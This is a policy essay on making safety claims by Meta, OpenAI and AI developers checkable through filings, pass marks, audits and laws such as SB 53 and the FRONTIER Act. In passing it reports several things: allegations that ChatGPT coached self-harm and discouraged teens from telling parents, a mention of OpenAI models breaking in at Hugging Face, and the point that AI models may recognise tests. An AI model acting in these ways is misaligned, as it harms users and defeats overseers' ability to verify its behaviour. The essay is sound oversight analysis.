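On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in California, Meta settled with nearly all the other states. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists 51 parties (47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories), though some reports count 52. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge has approved the agreement, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026).

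Reports of the sum also vary, mainly because Meta owes about $5 billion of it only if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and payments. CyberInsider, citing New Jersey's attorney general, gives a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion.

In the settlement, Meta agreed to a two-hour daily limit and a midnight-to-6am block for teenagers, both of which a parent can lift. It must also answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. Testers could check this by filing reports from teenage accounts and timing the answers, but they would need to know whether an automatic acknowledgement counts. Some descriptions of the settlement are less precise than its terms. For example, California announced "a ban" on showing teenagers the number of likes, but Calvert writes that a supervising parent can switch the numbers back on.

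An independent auditor, whom both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must approve, will check compliance. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, by Bansal and Hendrix (2026), describes the auditor's access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, which will provide much more information than the public reports in New Mexico. The auditor and the states will check whether Meta makes the changes and whether they work as intended, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*.

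| | New Mexico judgment | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Meta reports on itself, and the state reviews the reports | An independent auditor and a committee of attorneys general |
| What the public can read | Meta's twice-yearly reports to the court | Probably not the audit reports |
| What happens after a failure | The state can ask the judge for new orders or penalties | Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness; the auditor's other recommendations are not binding |
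| How long it lasts | Five years, not counting appeals if Meta posts a bond | Mostly ten years; at first five for the daily limit and night block |

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the auditor but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore learn that an auditor is checking Meta without learning what the auditor found. The weakness of New Mexico's arrangement is that Meta writes the reports, although anyone can read them. A state with evidence from both arrangements could more easily notice if Meta's public account differed from its internal records, but New Mexico is not part of the settlement.

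The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Deception law already prohibited such statements, but making one would now also violate a court order. An independent research foundation will receive data from users who agree to share it. This arrangement could work like a large data-donation panel and give the public some of the evidence it can't get from the audit reports.

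### The suits against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they filed separately, under their own consumer-protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

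OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day. Those figures describe typical use, while the lawsuits concern conversations that may be rare but very harmful. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand OpenAI's records, which could show how often such conversations happen and what the company knew about them.

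Florida had filed its own suit in June, also naming Sam Altman as a defendant. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's office, 2026) includes several kinds of statement that would need different evidence. A court might find OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" too vague to be false, because it is close to general praise. The complaint also cites a post promoting ChatGPT as safe for teenagers by default. The post describes the product as it was then, so a court could compare it with the protections that were on at the time and the accounts they covered. In September 2025, for example, some of OpenAI's protections for teenagers came on automatically only after a parent and a teenager had linked their accounts.

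Florida also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping with health and business without disclosing that it makes mistakes. OpenAI could point to the warning about mistakes in ChatGPT's chat window. The court would then face the same question as in Meta's case, whether a disclosure in one place corrects the impression a company gives in another. Some of Florida's evidence on this point is weak. The complaint cites a study that found errors in about 45 per cent of answers, but the study tested several chatbots on questions about news, not health.

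The FTC can demand internal records without first filing a lawsuit. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. A subpoena does not establish that a company did anything wrong, and the public may never see the documents unless the FTC brings a case.

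## Reporting rules that would make safety claims checkable

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but usually years after the company made its claim. In 2026, jurors in New Mexico saw Meta's 2019 research on child safety. A reporting rule could require a company to publish the basic facts when it makes a claim, so that outsiders could test the claim without a court order.

### A model filing

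Eight entries would cover most safety features. Suppose a social network announces, "We're making it harder for teens to find self-harm content, and connecting them with support." Nobody can test that claim as written. The network and the details below are invented.

| Entry | What the company files |
|---|---|
| Exact function | When a teenager searches for a term on the company's self-harm list, or a misspelling of one, the app shows a helpline and no posts, accounts or suggested searches |
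| Users covered | Every account with a stated or estimated age of 13 to 17 in the United States, on iPhone and Android, for searches in English and Spanish |
| Release date | 1 March 2027 for new accounts, 30 April 2027 for existing ones |
| Measure and pass mark | The share of test searches that bring up a post, account or suggestion, or no helpline; the company claims less than 1 per cent |
| Known limits | Does not cover the website, slang less than two weeks old, or children whom the company mistakes for adults |
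| Means of testing | Researchers may open teenage test accounts without telling the company, which will not ban them for it; a children's charity holds a secret pool of 5,000 test searches |
| Changes since release | None so far; earlier versions of the filing will stay online |
| Withdrawal | 30 days' public notice, with a reason, before the company removes or weakens the filter |

Several disputes over Instagram were about facts that belong in such a filing. Meta said its prompt about hurtful comments was not meant to appear when two users follow each other, which the filing would have listed as a known limit. Testers could not tell when Meta had dropped nine of its safety tools, and a withdrawal notice would have given the date.

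The pass mark matters most, because without one testers have to choose their own. Fairplay's testers did, and the California State Assembly then reported that "just 17%" of Meta's tools worked as described, a figure that counts only tools with the top grade. If Meta had filed its own pass marks, readers could have compared the results with the company's claims.

This filing covers only whether the filter works as described. If the company also claims that the filter protects teenagers, it should file a second measure, with a target and a date. One such measure is the share of teenagers who say in a survey that they saw self-harm material in the past week.

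Promises of resources need different entries. A company that pledges computing power to safety research could file the amount it will provide each year, the kind of chip, the research that counts toward the pledge and the name of the auditor who will check the records.

### How many tests a pass mark needs

Suppose a tester draws searches at random from the charity's pool and the filter blocks every one. If the filter really failed on 1 per cent of searches, it would get through *n* of them without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the tester needs enough searches to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

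0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one search in 100 fails, a firm would need to run 299 searches without a failure. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a close estimate, in this case 300. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 searches, which is practical only with automated testing. A perfect score on a few trials is weak evidence. If Google had deleted the route on all eight of Accountable Tech's clinic trips in 2023, its true retention rate could still have been as high as 31 per cent.

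Now suppose the tester runs 300 searches and two fail. The observed rate is 0.67 per cent, which looks like a pass. But a filter with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have two or fewer failures with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁹ + 44,850 × 0.01² × 0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.049 + 0.149 + 0.224 = 0.42

A filter that just misses the company's claimed failure rate would still have two or fewer failures in this test 42 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can say only that the failure rate is below about 2.1 per cent. To support the company's claim despite two failures, the tester would have needed 628 searches.

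| Failures allowed | Searches needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a filter with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

Companies have a reason to prefer the longer tests, because a filter ten times better than its pass mark would still fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time (last column).

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who repeats the 299-search test until the filter passes will eventually approve a bad filter. A filter with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, but about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The company should therefore have to file every test it runs, including those the filter fails.

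The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent and resemble what teenagers type. Three hundred misspellings of one word are closer to one trial than to 300. Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be too high, because if teenagers make a million such searches a week, 10,000 could get past the filter. Once the company has published the figure, people can debate whether it is acceptable.

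### What happened when medicine tried this

Medical researchers could once run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, or measure many outcomes and emphasise the best. Trial registration is meant to prevent both. The sponsor, usually a drug company or university, enters each trial in a public database near its start and states its main outcome in advance.

Registration spread quickly once it affected publication. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would stop publishing unregistered trials. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) reported that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, around the journals' deadline.

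Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Researchers had begun registering their outcomes in advance around that time, which may explain part of the fall. But standard care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

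Sponsors did worse at reporting results. US law requires sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of finishing the main measurements. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of these trials on time (41 per cent) and for 2,686 in total (64 per cent). The Food and Drug Administration could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any.

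The agency sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. It had already sent dozens of preliminary warning letters, and most recipients then filed their results. So even a letter seems to work when it names a particular trial, but the agency wrote to too few sponsors to show whether letters would work across the whole register.

Someone also has to compare the register with what sponsors later publish. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading journals. Researchers had reported outcomes properly in only nine of the trials, and had added 357 outcomes across the 67 without saying so. A register of safety claims would need similar checks, or companies could change what they measure after seeing the results.

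The journals' rule worked without a regulator having to prosecute anyone, because researchers needed to publish. App stores could similarly refuse to display safety claims that have no filing. A regulator could treat such claims as unsupported, which would fit the existing rule that companies need evidence before they make factual claims.

### What AI laws already require

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are based largely on California's SB 53. Both require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois governor signed the law on 7 July 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027, with some duties starting a year later.

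The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models.

| Entry in the model filing | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact function | How the company "approaches" safeguards | How it "handles" them, "in detail" | As in California | The safeguards for each model |
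| Users covered | The model's intended uses, languages and restrictions | Same | Same | Intended uses and restrictions |
| Release date | The model's | Same | Same | Same |
| Measure and pass mark | The company's own thresholds and a summary of results | Same | Same, with the summary in machine-readable form | The company's own risk levels, its results and why it accepts the risk |
| Known limits | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry | Conditions in which the company's reasoning would no longer hold |
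| Means of testing | How far outside evaluators took part | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Changes | New framework and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Numbered versions with a dated list of changes |
| Withdrawal | No advance notice | No advance notice | No advance notice | No advance notice |
| Who can read it | The public, with redactions | Same | Same | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed to deal with risks |

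The EU code requires the most detail, but companies give most of it only to the regulator. The American laws require companies to publish documents, but these are less detailed. All four let the company set its own standard for passing, and none requires it to announce in advance that it is removing a safeguard. They also concern severe risks from AI models, so they would not have required a filing for Instagram's message limits or OpenAI's Media Manager.

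The laws also set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The EU code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the four items on California's incident form: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form has no entry for which safeguard failed or whether the company has repaired it.

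Illinois requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". With these, a researcher could compare many models automatically but would still have to collect the files from each developer's website. H.R. 8094, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add a central location for machine-readable disclosures about AI models.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has followed the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework, even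 if that framework is weak. The law guarantees the state access only to the redacted report, so officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction was justified.

### What Carnegie recommends for California

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published its guide to carrying out SB 53 on 10 November 2026. Ziosi and twelve co-authors write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They support letting companies design their own safeguards while the government checks the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the same "trust but verify" approach before SB 53 passed.

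Carnegie recommends that California strengthen the organisations that test and assess AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state will also have to decide how detailed safety frameworks must be. Of these measures, requiring more detail would help outsiders most, because an auditor can hardly test a company's "approach" to a risk. Carnegie's writers have inside knowledge of the field, and some have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one now at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports.

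*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two other California laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification, due by 16 November.

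### How deep should an audit go?

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four grades that would show how much an auditor saw, which the word "audited" alone does not. At the highest grade, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

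A company could name the grade in the "means of testing" entry of its filing. Readers would then know whether an auditor had inspected the evidence or mostly relied on the company's account of it. The grade would not show whether the company's standard was high enough, so the filing would still need a pass mark.

Nobody yet knows how to set a standard measure for the gravest risks. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with comparable reports and outside audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these depend on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist". That is a good reason not to require a number for every risk. A company could instead report that there is "no accepted measure" and explain what it relied on, much as OpenAI did for long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

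### A standards body run by the industry

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

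A shared body could write the common tests that audits now lack, and companies might show it material they would never publish. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. But an industry group would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, so an AI company that disliked a result could leave.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She listed measurement standards, ways to tell people outside the company about failed checks, and a duty to fix faults. The talks may produce measurement standards, but the other two probably need a law, because a company is unlikely to give its competitors the power to delay its product.

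### The federal FRONTIER Act

A Republican and a Democrat introduced a bill for such a law in Congress on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI has endorsed it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it.

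| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a framework; yearly audit of whether the company followed it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

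The top tier would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because the assessor would judge the framework itself. The assessor would have to report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. It would also have to send each report to the government and the company at the same time, making it harder for the company to soften a finding before the government sees it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors in the middle tier would need only basic competence and no licence.

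The bill also defines a serious incident more broadly than the state laws do. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it lasts, which removes SB 53's uncertainty about how to count a long violation.

Other parts of the bill would be weaker than current state law. Its ban on false statements covers only those in the report on each model that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. SB 53 also covers public statements elsewhere, such as a blog post about whether the company followed its framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill as "aimed at" overriding state laws such as SB 53, although general laws against deception would survive.

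The pass mark for the largest developers is also vague. Their safeguards must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could disagree completely about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. Assessors would have to submit their methods to get a licence, so those methods may become the standard in practice.

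The bill is inconsistent on redactions. It requires a developer to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, but offers officials only a redacted version of the audit. Congress could fix this by applying the first rule to audits.

The *Lancet* study of trial results suggests a further risk that the responsible agency might do little with its powers. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would license assessors and receive reports. If that office lacks staff, companies could file on time for years without anyone reading their reports.

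### Would companies announce less?

A company that has to file evidence for every claim may make fewer claims or use vaguer words, as SB 53 may already encourage AI developers to do. It would not matter much if companies stopped announcing features that did not work, but they might also stop telling parents about useful tools.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring the basic entries for each feature, whether or not the company advertises it, just as trial registration is tied to the trial itself. A large platform would then have to list each child-safety setting, who has it and when it changed. It would need to file a pass mark only if it claimed that the setting worked. Some companies would choose easy marks, but readers could at least see that a filter advertised as letting through "fewer than 20 per cent" of searches was weak.

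In the United States, companies could also challenge such rules as forced speech. According to the California State Assembly, courts have blocked the state's requirement that online services assess risks to children before launch, and a separate duty to disclose how many minors use a platform. Both cases are continuing. A rule requiring evidence only for a company's own factual claims would probably be easier to defend than one requiring the company to describe the harm its product might do. The duty to list every setting falls between the two.

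### Could companies build for the test?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. A social network could similarly block the exact searches in a published test but not close variants. Some of the repairs described earlier already covered only the examples that researchers had reported.

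A fixed public list of test questions is open to this objection. Testers can answer it by publishing their method but keeping the questions secret, replacing the questions regularly, and using accounts the company cannot identify. Surveys of real users would add protection because a company cannot reduce the harmful content teenagers report seeing just by recognising test accounts.

AI models are harder to test through ordinary-looking accounts, since they may still recognise a test from its content. Evaluators could compare test results with samples of real use, but they would need access from the company and a way to protect customers' privacy.

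### What should stay secret?

Companies rarely have a good reason to leave the release date, the users covered or the share of tests a feature failed out of a public filing. They do have a good reason to leave out a list of blocked search terms, which would help people avoid the filter, or a detailed account of how an AI company guards its models, which would help someone steal them. A published failure rate does reveal that a weakness exists, so a company might reasonably delay it for a few weeks while it fixes the problem.

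The American state laws allow redactions for trade secrets, which could be almost anything a competitor would like to know. A safer rule would let companies move sensitive details into a confidential annex that a regulator can read in full. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the annex on the day it files, as Apple does for its server software. If a dispute arose later, the regulator could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the annex.

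### Could small companies afford it?

The form itself would take little work to complete. A tester who takes two minutes over each search could run 299 in about ten hours, or 628 in 21. Testing in five languages would take five times as long, and a company would have to repeat the work after major changes. A start-up with one safety filter could manage this.

Deep audits, however, take a lot of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic and NCC Group's review of a single WhatsApp system each took one person's work for about half a year. A small company might have to choose between paying for such an audit and hiring an engineer to fix the faults it would find. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a sensible answer, because developers below $1 billion in AI spending would file reports but not pay for yearly audits. For social media, lawmakers could require the eight entries from any platform with a substantial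 number of child users, and outside audits only from the largest.

A small app can quickly attract many children, so a company's size is an imperfect guide to the harm it can do. Saving small companies money is therefore a better reason to excuse them from audits than from filing. If a developer tells parents that strangers cannot message their children on its app, it should already have tested whether that is true.
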